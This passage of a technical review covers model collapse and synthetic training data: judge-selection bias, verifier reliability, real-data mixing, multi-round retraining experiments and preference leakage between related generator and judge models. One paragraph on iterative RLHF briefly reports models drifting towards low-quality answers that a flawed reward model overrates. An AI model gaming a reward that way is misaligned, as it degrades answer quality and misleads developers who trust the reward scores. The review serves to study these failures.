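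Real improvement can hide the bias for a while. Suppose half of the first generator's answers are good, a good answer beats a bad one 75% of the time, and quality and the habit are unrelated. With very many candidates per prompt, each round triples the odds of a good answer and multiplies the odds of the habit by 1.5. After five rounds, 99.6% of the answers are good and 46% have the habit. From then on, the answers differ very little in quality, so the judge chooses mostly by style.

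A selector can have such a bias without anyone intending it. Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image generator on its own CIFAR-10 pictures, making 50,000 each round and keeping 2,500. Their selector favoured pictures that a classifier could label with confidence, whatever the label. The ten classes' shares of the pictures still became steadily less equal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

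### What real data keep in the loop

Now let a fraction s of each training set be selected synthetic data and the rest be real. The next distribution is

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − s) · p_real(x) + s · pₜ(x) · Hₜ(x).

The second term can't be negative, so every output keeps at least 1 − s times its real probability. If half the data are real, a case that makes up 0.1% of real text can't fall below 0.05%. Rare outputs become rarer but don't disappear, as long as the real data contain them and the student learns them.

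Ferbach and colleagues proved that selection still keeps the average of e^r, where r is the reward, above its level in the real data. They also proved that the distance from the real distribution remains bounded if s, the synthetic share of the training data, is below 1/K, which is a quarter when choosing among K = 4 images. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In their image experiment, two thirds of the training set was real photographs, and the classes stayed roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

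The table follows the stylistic habit under different mixtures, assuming that it also appears in 10% of the real data.

| Round | Two answers, no real data | Two answers, 10% real | Two answers, 50% real | Very many answers, no real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 11% | 14% |
| 5 | 22% | 19% | 12% | 46% |
| 10 | 43% | 28% | 12% | 86% |
| 20 | 85% | 43% | 12% | over 99% |
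| In the limit | 100% | 55% | 12% | 100% |

Mixing in 50% real data nearly cancels the bias, while 10% mostly delays it. Selection multiplies the frequency of a rare habit by 1.2 each round, and adding real data multiplies it by s, the model-generated share of the mix. The habit therefore spreads when 1.2s exceeds 1, which happens when less than one sixth of the data is real. With 10% real data, its frequency would settle near 44% even if the habit were almost absent from the real text.

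### What a verifier has to know

Climbing towards a selector's preferences is useful if the selector prefers correct answers. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, asked how reliable a verifier must be. They considered questions with two possible answers, on which the generator is wrong with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. A student that trains on unlimited accepted answers becomes perfectly accurate if p is below

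p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ),

and gets everything wrong if p is above it. The condition is the same as requiring that most of the accepted answers be correct.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The threshold for the generator's error rate is then 75%. At an error rate of 70%, 56% of the accepted answers are correct, which is enough, but at 80% only 43% are correct and the student learns the opposite of the truth. Without a verifier, the threshold is 50%.

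The jump between perfect and useless comes from assuming unlimited data and treating the generator's mistakes much like random noise that a majority of correct answers can outweigh. Real generators make systematic mistakes. If they consistently get one kind of question wrong and the verifier accepts those answers, a majority of correct answers to other kinds of questions won't correct the errors. In simulations with limited data, Feng and colleagues found that a weak verifier could work best with around 10,000 accepted examples and worse with more.

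The verifier needs some ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones where the generator fails, even if it can't write a correct answer itself. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this ability. Suppose a generator is wrong on 30% of questions. One verifier is wrong on 20%, but all its mistakes coincide with the generator's. It accepts every correct answer and two thirds of the wrong ones, so 78% of the accepted answers are correct. A second verifier is wrong on 30% of questions, independently of the generator, and 84% of the answers it accepts are correct. A verifier identical to the generator would accept every answer. This is a reason to avoid checking a model's output with a closely related model, apart from any preference that model may have for a familiar style.

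Selecting by the generator's own confidence has a similar weakness. If the reward is the logarithm of the probability the generator gave an answer, and there are very many candidates, one round of selection has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 and adds no knowledge. Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute the eigenvalues of matrices, which describe how a matrix stretches space. For 60% of test matrices, at least one of 50 candidate answers was within 1% of the truth, but the candidate with the highest probability was that close for only 19%.

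### A few correct answers from outside

Selection can't help with a question that the generator never answers correctly. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by adding a weak outside source, such as human annotators. In each round, the current model writes k answers to every prompt, and a reliable test keeps a correct one if there is one. The prompts without a correct answer go to the outside source, which has to answer at least a fraction β of them correctly. Nobody needs to know which of its answers are correct, and the prompts it gets right may be the easiest ones. The kept answers and all of the outside source's answers, right or wrong, join a growing pool that is used to train the next model.

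The share of unsolved prompts shrinks by at least a factor of 1 − β each round. The outside answers also have a fixed total weight α in each round, so once the model starts to produce a correct answer, further correct copies outweigh the old mistakes. To bring the final error down to ε, it is enough to run

ln(2/ε)/β + 2α/(βε) + 1

rounds, with k of the order of 1/β. If the outside source is right only 10% of the time, and both α and the target error are 1%, this comes to 74 rounds. With 7,000 prompts, the theorem asks for about 175 answers to each prompt per round.

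The guarantee requires little of the outside source, but its other requirements are strong. The test must never make a mistake, and the student must exactly reproduce the answer frequencies for every prompt, however little weight that prompt has. The guarantee also covers only the prompts in the training set. The most doubtful assumption is that β stays fixed, because the unsolved prompts become harder as the easy ones drop out. Amin and colleagues suggest that people could keep up with the harder prompts by correcting the improved model's near misses. They also acknowledge that if one could run the test directly on the outside answers, asking again until an answer passed would solve the problem without a loop.

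### A biased verifier over many rounds

Feng and colleagues allow an imperfect verifier but analyse only one selection step, while Amin and colleagues analyse many rounds with a perfect test. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses an imperfect verifier over many rounds, again using linear regression. The verifier has its own slightly wrong weights and accepts an example if the answer is close enough to what those weights predict.

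At first, selection helps by discarding examples that stray too far, which reduces the random error left over from a small real dataset. Over many rounds, however, the student's weights converge to the verifier's, as long as the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter verifier speeds up this convergence but doesn't change the final weights.

Whether the loop improves the student in the long run depends on whether the first model or the verifier was closer to the truth. If the first model has a squared error of 0.1 and the verifier 0.04, the student improves to 0.04. If the verifier's error is 0.25, the student ends up worse than it began, even if it improved for the first few rounds. A developer who checks during those rounds could easily conclude, wrongly, that the loop is helping. The convergence proof uses a specially arranged set of inputs, though Yi and colleagues saw the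 same pattern in simulations with random ones.

### When less data beats more

Selection also shrinks the training set, so it helps only when the remaining examples make up for the discarded ones. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, calculated when this happens. In their model, a straight boundary divides two classes of points, and the generator labels the points using a boundary that may be tilted relative to the true one. A selector then chooses which points to keep by their distance from its own boundary. Points far from the selector's boundary are easy, and those near it are hard.

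Keeping all the data was best in three of the paper's four simulated cases. Keeping only a small selection of hard points was best only when data were abundant and the generator was accurate. The paper also proves that if one must discard a fixed share of a very large dataset and has an excellent selector, it is best to keep the hard points when the generator is excellent and the easy points when it is poor.

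The geometry explains the switch. Hard points show most precisely where the boundary runs, but they are also the points that a poor generator, whose boundary is tilted, is most likely to mislabel.

Dohmatob and colleagues use this to explain some conflicting results in mathematical reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 selected examples solved 56.7% of the problems, against 53.3% for one trained on the full pool of 59,000. On the hardest AIME problems, accuracy was 28.4% with 1,000 examples and 64.9% with a million. They attribute the difference to the base model being a strong generator for typical problems and a weak one for the hardest. This explanation fits, but the datasets differed in origin as well as size, and training on 10,000 examples gave better results on the hard problems than training on 114,000. The theory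 covers a single round of selection, and they leave repeated selection and retraining to later work.

### Selectors that change too

Most of these models keep the selector fixed, but developers often retrain a reward model on people's ratings of the latest model's answers, hoping to correct the reward model's mistakes. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show that this can fail. A model's outputs affect its current reward and also become training data for the next version of the reward model. Standard training methods ignore the second effect. The model moves towards low-quality answers that the reward model overrates, and retraining on those answers can reinforce the error. In small tests, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. Gauthier and colleagues propose penalising outputs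 according to how they would shift the reward model.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users whose preferences also change, moving slightly each round towards whatever the generator now produces. Without real data, an output with a large enough head start takes over completely, and people come to prefer it. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised their share from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while an initial preference for cats led to cats dominating instead.

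When 90% of each training set consisted of real photographs, both runs stayed close to an even mix. Wei and colleagues also prove that enough real data lead to a single outcome regardless of the starting point, but with the experiment's settings, the proof applies only if no more than about one example in ten billion is synthetic. Even if users had almost no preferences, it would require more than five sixths of the data to be real.

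*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) proposes alternating between selectors with conflicting rewards to preserve variety. In the many-candidate formula, a round that multiplies a habit's odds by 1.5 exactly cancels one that divides them by 1.5. Alternation does not counteract a bias that the selectors share, so two judges from one model family could still push the loop in the same direction.

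## Experiments that retrain models for several rounds

The proofs cover discrete distributions, Gaussian distributions and regressions. Nobody can calculate in the same way what a language model loses when it learns from its own text, so researchers retrain models over several rounds and measure the result. Training is expensive, so most of these experiments have used small models and about ten rounds.

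### Wikipedia articles and beam search

In a 2024 paper, Shumailov and colleagues reported the experiment that made model collapse widely known. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta had pretrained, on wikitext2, a set of Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. They cut the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations formed a new training set as large as the original. A model that made no errors would have reproduced the articles word for word. They trained the next model on these continuations and had it continue the original blocks, and so on for nine generations. They ran the whole sequence five times with different random seeds.

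On real Wikipedia test articles, the model's perplexity (lower is better) was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real training articles. When the loop kept no real articles, later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher than 34. Even the highest, 62, was well below 115, so the later models had kept part of what the first one learned. Performance fell only slightly in another version, where each round's training set included a random 10% of the original data. The models in that version also trained for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real articles.

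The generated text deteriorated more than these averages suggest. Given a passage about the builders of English parish churches, the first model wrote about revival architecture, with muddled dates. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models wrote a growing share of text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but they also wrote the improbable passages that led Shumailov and colleagues to report collapse.

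They generated text with beam search, which encouraged this. At each step, beam search extends the partial continuations it has kept and keeps the five most probable results. Its final output is close to the most probable continuation and is the same every time. Suppose that in 1,000 similar passages the model gives one ending a probability of 60% and another 40%. Sampling at a temperature of 1 would produce about 600 of the first and 400 of the second. Beam search would produce 1,000 of the first, and the next model would learn that the second never occurs. A larger dataset reduces chance losses, but it wouldn't prevent this one, because beam search discards the less likely ending every time.

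Discarding the real articles increased the damage, because nothing in the new training set could correct an error. Real text still served as the prompt for every continuation, and the researchers used real validation articles to pick the best model each round. They point out that selecting models this way may have made the damage look smaller than it would be in practice.

Because beam search tends to repeat phrases, Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop with a strong penalty on repetition. Perplexity then doubled compared with the original. Repetition alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the decline, but the penalty introduces its own distortion by pushing the model towards improbable words. The researchers note that complete collapse may or may not happen within a few rounds, and that its speed depends heavily on the details.

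### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues sampled text at random instead of using beam search, and compared replacing the earlier data each round with adding to it. They trained every model from scratch. The original data were TinyStories, about 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data were already synthetic. Human writing has a much longer tail of rare words and patterns, and might lose more.

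The round 1 model was trained on the original stories. Each later round consisted of sampling as much new text as TinyStories contains, then training a new model for one pass through the data. The table gives each model's average loss on the original kind of story.

| Model and sampling temperature | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulate | Round 4, replace | Round 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
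| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 12 million parameters, 1.0 | 2.06 | 1.94 | 2.72 | not run |
| Llama 2, 42 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
| Llama 2, about 125 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

When model output replaced the training data in each of ten rounds, the smallest model's perplexity rose from about 6 to 18 at a sampling temperature of 1. At 0.3, it rose to about 19,000, so the model predicted real stories hardly better than by guessing. The lower temperature made each model's output more predictable, and the next model learned to assign almost no probability to anything else. When the original stories stayed in the training pool, a temperature of 0.3 did almost no harm.

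Accumulating data might outperform replacing it only because the pool grows, reaching four times the size of the original dataset by the fourth round. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this with a purely synthetic training set that grew at the same rate. The smallest model's loss still rose from 1.82 to 2.18, which is lower than the 2.39 reached with ordinary replacement but clearly higher than the 1.74 reached with accumulation. This order matches their regression theorem.

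The accumulate loop improved the models slightly, but longer training probably explains much of this. In runs with only a fifth of the stories, the first model had a loss of 2.56 after one pass. Four rounds of accumulation, which added three batches of synthetic stories, lowered the loss to 2.28, while three passes through the original stories lowered it to 1.99.

They also ran both loops with other kinds of models, including a diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. When synthetic molecules replaced the earlier training data, nearly all the decline in performance over eight rounds came in the first round of training on them. When synthetic molecules were added to the earlier data, the loss stayed roughly constant.

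The other model was a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. It can generate new images from random numbers. The original data came from CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 photographs of faces. In the replace loop, the error rose quickly until every model produced essentially one face. In the accumulate loop, the error rose much more slowly. The generated faces continued to vary in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer appeared.

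The model could still accurately reconstruct glasses when given a real photograph of someone wearing them, but it had stopped generating them unprompted, and only unprompted images enter the next training set. The language-model experiment could easily have missed a similar disappearance because it relied mainly on average loss.

### A training set that stops growing

A pool of data that grows each round eventually becomes too large to train on in full. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of constant size. If the sample is as large as the original dataset, about 50% of it is real data in the second round, 10% in the tenth and 1% in the hundredth.

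Kazdan and colleagues tried this on Gaussians, regression, a method for smoothing data points into a curve, language models trained from scratch on TinyStories, and fine-tuning. In all five cases, the error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement. The error usually levelled off. They describe the result both as gradual degradation and as a plateau, and the language model runs are too short to tell which is right.

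The researchers tested full accumulation and replacement on much larger models than those in the earlier experiments, using Google's Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models for ten rounds on HelpSteer2, a collection of instructions and answers, with about 12,500 examples per round. Replacement raised the loss at all three sizes, and accumulation did not. This extends the earlier finding to models more than a hundred times as large, though fine-tuning on so few examples mainly changes how a model answers. Six of the seven researchers had also worked on the TinyStories experiment, so this is not an independent replication.

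Kazdan and colleagues then tested whether the number of real examples or their share of the training set matters more. They fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter model once on each of many mixtures and found that both mattered. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about a thousand synthetic ones lowered the loss. With more than 1,024, adding synthetic examples almost always raised the loss, and removing them sometimes lowered it more than doubling the number of real ones did.

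The threshold probably doesn't carry over to other tasks. The benefit for small datasets may also be overstated, because the generator had learned from HelpSteer2 and its answers could pass on information from real examples that the student never saw. Someone with only 128 real examples would have a worse generator.

### Several models in one loop

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, built a training loop with two or three models. In the simplest case, one model had a private set of science questions, the other had a private set of school mathematics problems, and both shared a collection of books. Each round, both models completed prompts from their own subject, and the completions went into a common pool. Each model then trained on 12,500 examples, drawn partly from this pool and partly from its original real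 data.

The table shows losses for two one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. The last three columns give the loss after 15 rounds with different fractions of synthetic data, where the real data is split evenly between the books and the private set.

| Model and test | Start | No synthetic data | Half synthetic | All synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
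| Mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

When half the training data was synthetic, each model became much better at the other's subject and barely worse at its own. The synthetic answers carried information from one private dataset to the other model. When no real data remained, the mathematics model became clearly worse at mathematics. The three-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern over eight rounds.

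The models' outputs also became more alike. Vu and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the two models' answers were on a scale with a maximum of 1. On the science questions, similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88 in the half-synthetic loop and fell slightly without synthetic data. Some of this convergence is welcome, since two models that learn the right answer will give similar answers, but the measure cannot distinguish it from a loss of legitimate variety. Vu and colleagues also note that, unlike a real web crawl, their loop added no new human text.

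Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked whether it is better to train one model on all the data or several models on separate parts. They split a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. After each round, they pooled and shuffled the models' output, then divided it equally among the models again. Like Shumailov and colleagues, they used beam search, and in the main version they kept no real text for training.

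A single model did best at first because it had the most real data. Its perplexity then rose quickly, while a group of 16 models started badly and slowly improved. For OPT-125m, one model had the lowest average perplexity over the first three rounds, and a group of four had the lowest over ten. For a 350-million-parameter model, a group of 16 did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text in each round helped the single model most and narrowed the gap, but larger groups still did better in longer loops.

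Hodel and West attribute this partly to the models exchanging text. One model's text may contain something another has not learned, whereas a model learns little from its own output. But splitting the data also means that each of 16 models trains on a sixteenth as much bad text per round, which would slow the damage even if the models were identical. Hodel and West acknowledge this effect, and in follow-up tests they found that training set size alone could not explain the whole difference. The main experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

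The benefit may also be temporary. Under the regression theorem of Wu and colleagues, a group of models that learn only from one another collapses regardless of its size. The convergence that Vu and colleagues measured also suggests that models that keep exchanging text may lose the differences that made the exchange useful. However, Schaffelder and Gatt, in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, found some independent support for using several sources, because fine-tuning on text from different generators helped preserve the breadth of a student model's output.

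### Rewriting and inventing text

Developers who add synthetic text to pretraining usually have a model rewrite real documents rather than write without a source. Each document supplies the subject and facts, and the model supplies the wording. If one web page in 100,000 describes a rare disease, about one rewrite in 100,000 will too, even if the model would rarely mention the disease unprompted. The model can still drop details, introduce mistakes or make the documents sound alike.

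When a model writes a text from scratch, such as a textbook chapter on a given topic, it also supplies the facts. It may omit facts it learned poorly or replace them with false ones. A detailed outline leaves less for the model to supply than a single keyword does. The training loop used by Shumailov and colleagues falls between rewriting and writing from scratch, because a real passage set the topic but the model generated the continuation.

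Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) made the largest direct comparison in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters and on up to 200 billion tokens, on different mixtures of web text and synthetic text. To produce the synthetic text, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers, and wrote textbook chapters on topics found on the web. They trained each model only once and did not add its output to the training data.

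Rewritten text alone was no better than ordinary web text, but a mixture of one third rewrites and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text with a fifth to a tenth of the training at larger data budgets. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text. A mixture with one third textbooks did better than web text after about 20 billion tokens, but one with two thirds still did worse. Rewrites by an 8-billion-parameter model were better than those by a 3-billion-parameter model, but using a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further improvement.

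These results seem to conflict with Dohmatob and colleagues' proof that even 1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving, but the proof assumes that the real training data follow the same distribution as the test data. Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages for training and tested on a range of more selected sources. Cleaner wording can help in that situation even if the rewriter makes some mistakes. It is unclear exactly what the rewrites contributed, because the web text's word frequencies were closer to those of the test data than the rewrites' were.

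They say the textbook results match the patterns that papers on model collapse predict. That is true if collapse means a higher error than with real data. The results don't show whether the error would grow over further rounds, which they acknowledge they did not investigate.

### What a rewriter adds

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, started from web text that others had already filtered for educational value, and counted the computing needed to generate the rewrites. With their 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter, rewriting a token takes more than five times as much computing as training a 200-million-parameter student on it, but only about 5% as much as training a 22-billion-parameter student on it. Partly for this reason, the best share of rewrites rose with the computing budget, from under 10% in the smallest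 runs to a predicted 32% at 10²² arithmetic operations.

They tested the prediction by training four 22-billion-parameter models with different shares of rewritten text, and the model with 32% did best. Its loss, measured as the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text, averaged 0.983, compared with 1.061 for the model trained only on real text. It also beat the model that had rewritten its training text on 10 of 16 test sources, with about a tenth of that model's training budget. Earlier work by Qin and colleagues had projected that paraphrases would stop helping above 7 billion parameters.

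About a third of that average gain comes from one collection of computer code. The rewriter had been trained on specialised code and mathematics data that the student's web text lacked, and its rewrites passed on some of that knowledge. On C4, a standard collection of ordinary web text, the rewrites made almost no difference. The experiment shows that a student can outperform its generator, but much of the benefit came from data that a closed loop wouldn't have.

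A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues comes closer to a closed loop. They limited the real data to 5 billion tokens and trained a rewriter of the same size as the student on them. A stronger outside model supplied 1,000 example rewrites, just enough to teach the rewriter its task. The rewriter then rewrote its own training data, and a new model was trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the model trained on the mixture did better than the best one trained on the originals alone.

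The rewrites added hardly any new information, so the benefit must have come mainly from presenting the same information in different ways. Models trained on the originals alone began to overfit after about three passes, learning the exact wording at the expense of predicting new text. Rewrites delayed this, but on question answering, repeating the originals alone still worked better until the budget exceeded six passes.

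The best synthetic fraction varies widely between such studies. *Continually self-improving AI*, a work from 2026, adds two results with a trillion training tokens.

| Study | Synthetic text | Scale | Best synthetic fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Encyclopedia-style rewrites | All sizes tested | About 30% |
| Kang and colleagues | Question-and-answer rewrites | Smaller to larger runs | About 50%, falling to 30% |
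| Kang and colleagues | Invented textbooks | Smaller runs | Often under 5%, rising with scale |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | Synthesised documents | 3 to 6 billion parameters | 12.5%, rising to 25% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Rewrites by an outside model | 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations | Under 10%, rising to 32% |
| Roberts and colleagues | Rewrites by a model of the same size | 3 billion parameters, computing for 3 to 24 passes | 13%, rising to 71% |

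The 25% figure was also the highest fraction tested at that size, so the true optimum may be higher. In the runs by Roberts and colleagues with an outside rewriter, the best fraction for mathematics and code was 100%. The percentage at which synthetic data become harmful depends on what the generator has learned, how good the real text is, and whether the alternative is new real text or another pass through existing text.

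Some developers train models without any web text. *It's All Training* (2026) presents SYNTH, a fully synthetic corpus generated from selected seed sources. A 600-million-parameter model trained on SYNTH could answer questions without further training, while the same model trained on web text could not give any valid answers until it was trained further. Another model trained on SYNTH declined to answer questions about 67% of the people and things outside its seed sources, compared with 7% for a web-trained model. Declining is better than making up an answer, but it also shows how much such a model's knowledge depends on the choice of seeds.

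### From small loops to frontier models

The multi-round experiments agree on the direction of several effects. Discarding earlier data raised the error in models with 9 million to 27 billion parameters, and keeping it prevented most or all of the increase. When each round's data replaced the earlier data, overly predictable sampling made the damage much worse. These effects have clear causes and appear in different kinds of models, so they probably hold for frontier models too.

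The size of these effects is much harder to predict. When generated data replaced the previous training data each round in the TinyStories experiment, larger models degraded slightly less. By the fourth round, the loss had risen by 0.66 with 12 million parameters and by 0.53 with about 125 million. Hodel and West found the opposite when they fine-tuned a single model: the 350-million-parameter version deteriorated faster than the 125-million-parameter one. Because it is unclear whether degradation increases or decreases with model size, nobody can extrapolate the trend to models thousands of times larger.

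A small number of rounds can still cover a long period. Ten rounds cover a decade if a developer pretrains a new model once a year, but much less time if a program generates and trains on new answers every few days.

A more serious problem is that the loops bear little resemblance to what developers do in practice. The main experiments use unfiltered output and add no new human writing after the first round. By contrast, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining data with more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 17,000 times the size of TinyStories. About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web text. Kazdan and colleagues call their own set-up pessimistic because it ignores data quality. The large single-round studies use more realistic data, but they can't show whether small losses build up over several rounds.

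Running the same-size rewriting experiment for several rounds would help to close this gap. Each new model would rewrite the original documents to train the next one, and researchers would test it on rare facts as well as measuring its average loss. At 3 billion parameters, ten rounds with the largest budget used for that size would take about 2 × 10²² operations. Roberts and colleagues used roughly twice as many for their four 22-billion-parameter models.

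## Experiments that measure preference leakage

The retraining experiments mostly tested how well models predict real text, which does not involve a judge. Li and colleagues measured what happens when a judge takes part. They first posted the work in 2025 and published it at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference.

### The definition in symbols

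Write s_J(S) for the score that a related judge J gives student S's answers, and s_J′(S) for the score from an equally able unrelated judge J′. Preference leakage then means

E[s_J(S)] > E[s_J′(S)],

where E stands for the expected value. The comparison is between two judges of the same student. A good student may beat its rivals under every judge, and that is not leakage.

Li and colleagues modelled their definition of preference leakage on data leakage, in which a training set T and a test set E share items (T ∩ E ≠ ∅). They write LLM_G ∩ LLM_J ≠ ∅ for a generator and a judge that have something in common. The analogy is loose. Anyone with both datasets can check for data leakage by searching for shared items, but a relationship between two models only makes preference leakage possible, and one has to compare scores to find out whether it happened.

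### Three generators that also judge

The three generators were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Li and colleagues produced six students by fine-tuning separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B on each generator's answers to the 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with three passes through the data.

The experiments started from the pretrained versions of Mistral and Qwen because the instruction-tuned versions might have been trained on another model's answers. This precaution is sensible but incomplete, since pretraining text from the web can also contain model output.

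The students then answered questions from two public benchmarks, Arena-Hard, which has 500 difficult questions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 and a scoring method that corrects for judges' bias toward long answers. A judge compared answers from two students built on the same base model and picked the better one, with ties allowed only on Arena-Hard. The three generators yielded three pairs of students per base model, and each generator judged every pair. Because the students in a pair shared a base model, prompts and training settings, any consistent difference between them should come from the generators' answers.

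### Deriving the score

Take the student of GPT-4o and the student of Gemini. Let a be the share of comparisons that GPT-4o's student wins when GPT-4o judges, and a′ the share it wins when Gemini judges. Let b be the share that Gemini's student wins when Gemini judges, and b′ its share when GPT-4o judges. The average for GPT-4o's student is m = (a + a′)/2, and for Gemini's student it is n = (b + b′)/2. The preference leakage score is

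PLS = ½ · [(a − m)/m + (b − n)/n].

The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's result from its own judge exceeds its average result from both judges, averaged over the two students. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other student 40%, each student averages 50%. Because 60% is a fifth higher than 50%, the score is 20%.

Li and colleagues calculate an example from the Mistral students' results on AlpacaEval 2.0. GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of comparisons with GPT-4o judging and 36.8% with Gemini judging. The first figure is 19.9% above their average of 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% with Gemini judging and 44.9% with GPT-4o judging, and the first figure is 16.9% above that student's average. The mean of 19.9% and 16.9% is 18.4%.

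Without ties, one student's wins are the other's losses, and the formula reduces to

PLS = (a − a′) / (4m(1 − m)).

When the two students are equally successful, m is 50% and the denominator is 1, so the score equals the gap between the two judges in percentage points. The same gap produces a higher score when one student is more successful than the other. For example, a gap of 20 points gives a score of 20% when m is 50%, but 31% when m is 20%.

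The score therefore combines the biases of both judges. Suppose an unbiased judge would give GPT-4o's student a share q, while GPT-4o adds δ to its own student's share and Gemini adds ε to its own. GPT-4o then gives its student a = q + δ, and Gemini gives that same student a′ = q − ε, so the gap is δ + ε. The true quality q cancels out, which is a major strength of the measure. But a score of 20% between equal students could come from two judges that each add 10 points to their own student's share, or from one that adds 20 and one that is unbiased.

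### Results for six pairs of judges

Li and colleagues later added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, as a fourth judge. The table gives all six pairs.

| Generators and judges | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
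| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −6.7% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 13.0% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 16.5% | 7.1% | 18.5% | 11.1% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −4.4% | −2.6% | 0.0% | 1.7% |

Four pairs have clearly positive scores on both benchmarks and with both students, which is unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions. When Li and colleagues resampled the 500 Arena-Hard questions 10,000 times, the scores for GPT-4o with Gemini and Llama with Gemini were significantly above zero for both students, but the score for GPT-4o with Llama was not. In three repeats with the Mistral students, the standard deviation of the scores was about one point or less.

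The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Rewording the judges' instructions raised the preference leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard, but lowered it from 18.4% to 16.5% on AlpacaEval. The effect also appeared in Chinese, where an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 student had an average score of 32.1% on Chinese versions of the two benchmarks, compared with 25.7% on the English ones.

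GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 are the pair with almost no leakage. The −6.7% score looks like an outlier, since the three repeats averaged 0.5%. A score of zero would mean that δ and ε sum to zero, which wouldn't prove that both judges are fair. Li and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to prefer Llama's students to its own, which would offset any preference Llama had for its own students. They suggest that GPT-4o favored Llama's style and that the students inherited it, citing older comparisons in which GPT-4 rated Llama 2 more highly than people did.

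That explanation is plausible, but the evidence concerns earlier models, and it does not cover Claude, whose pairing with Llama also produced almost no leakage. Llama 3.3 may instead have had little preference for its own students. A small comparison with human judgments is consistent with this. Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, agreeing with one another about 79% of the time, and Li and colleagues used the majority verdict as the standard. Gemini favoured its students most relative to that standard, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. With 100 questions, each win share has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the comparison can reveal a strong bias but cannot reliably rank two weak ones.

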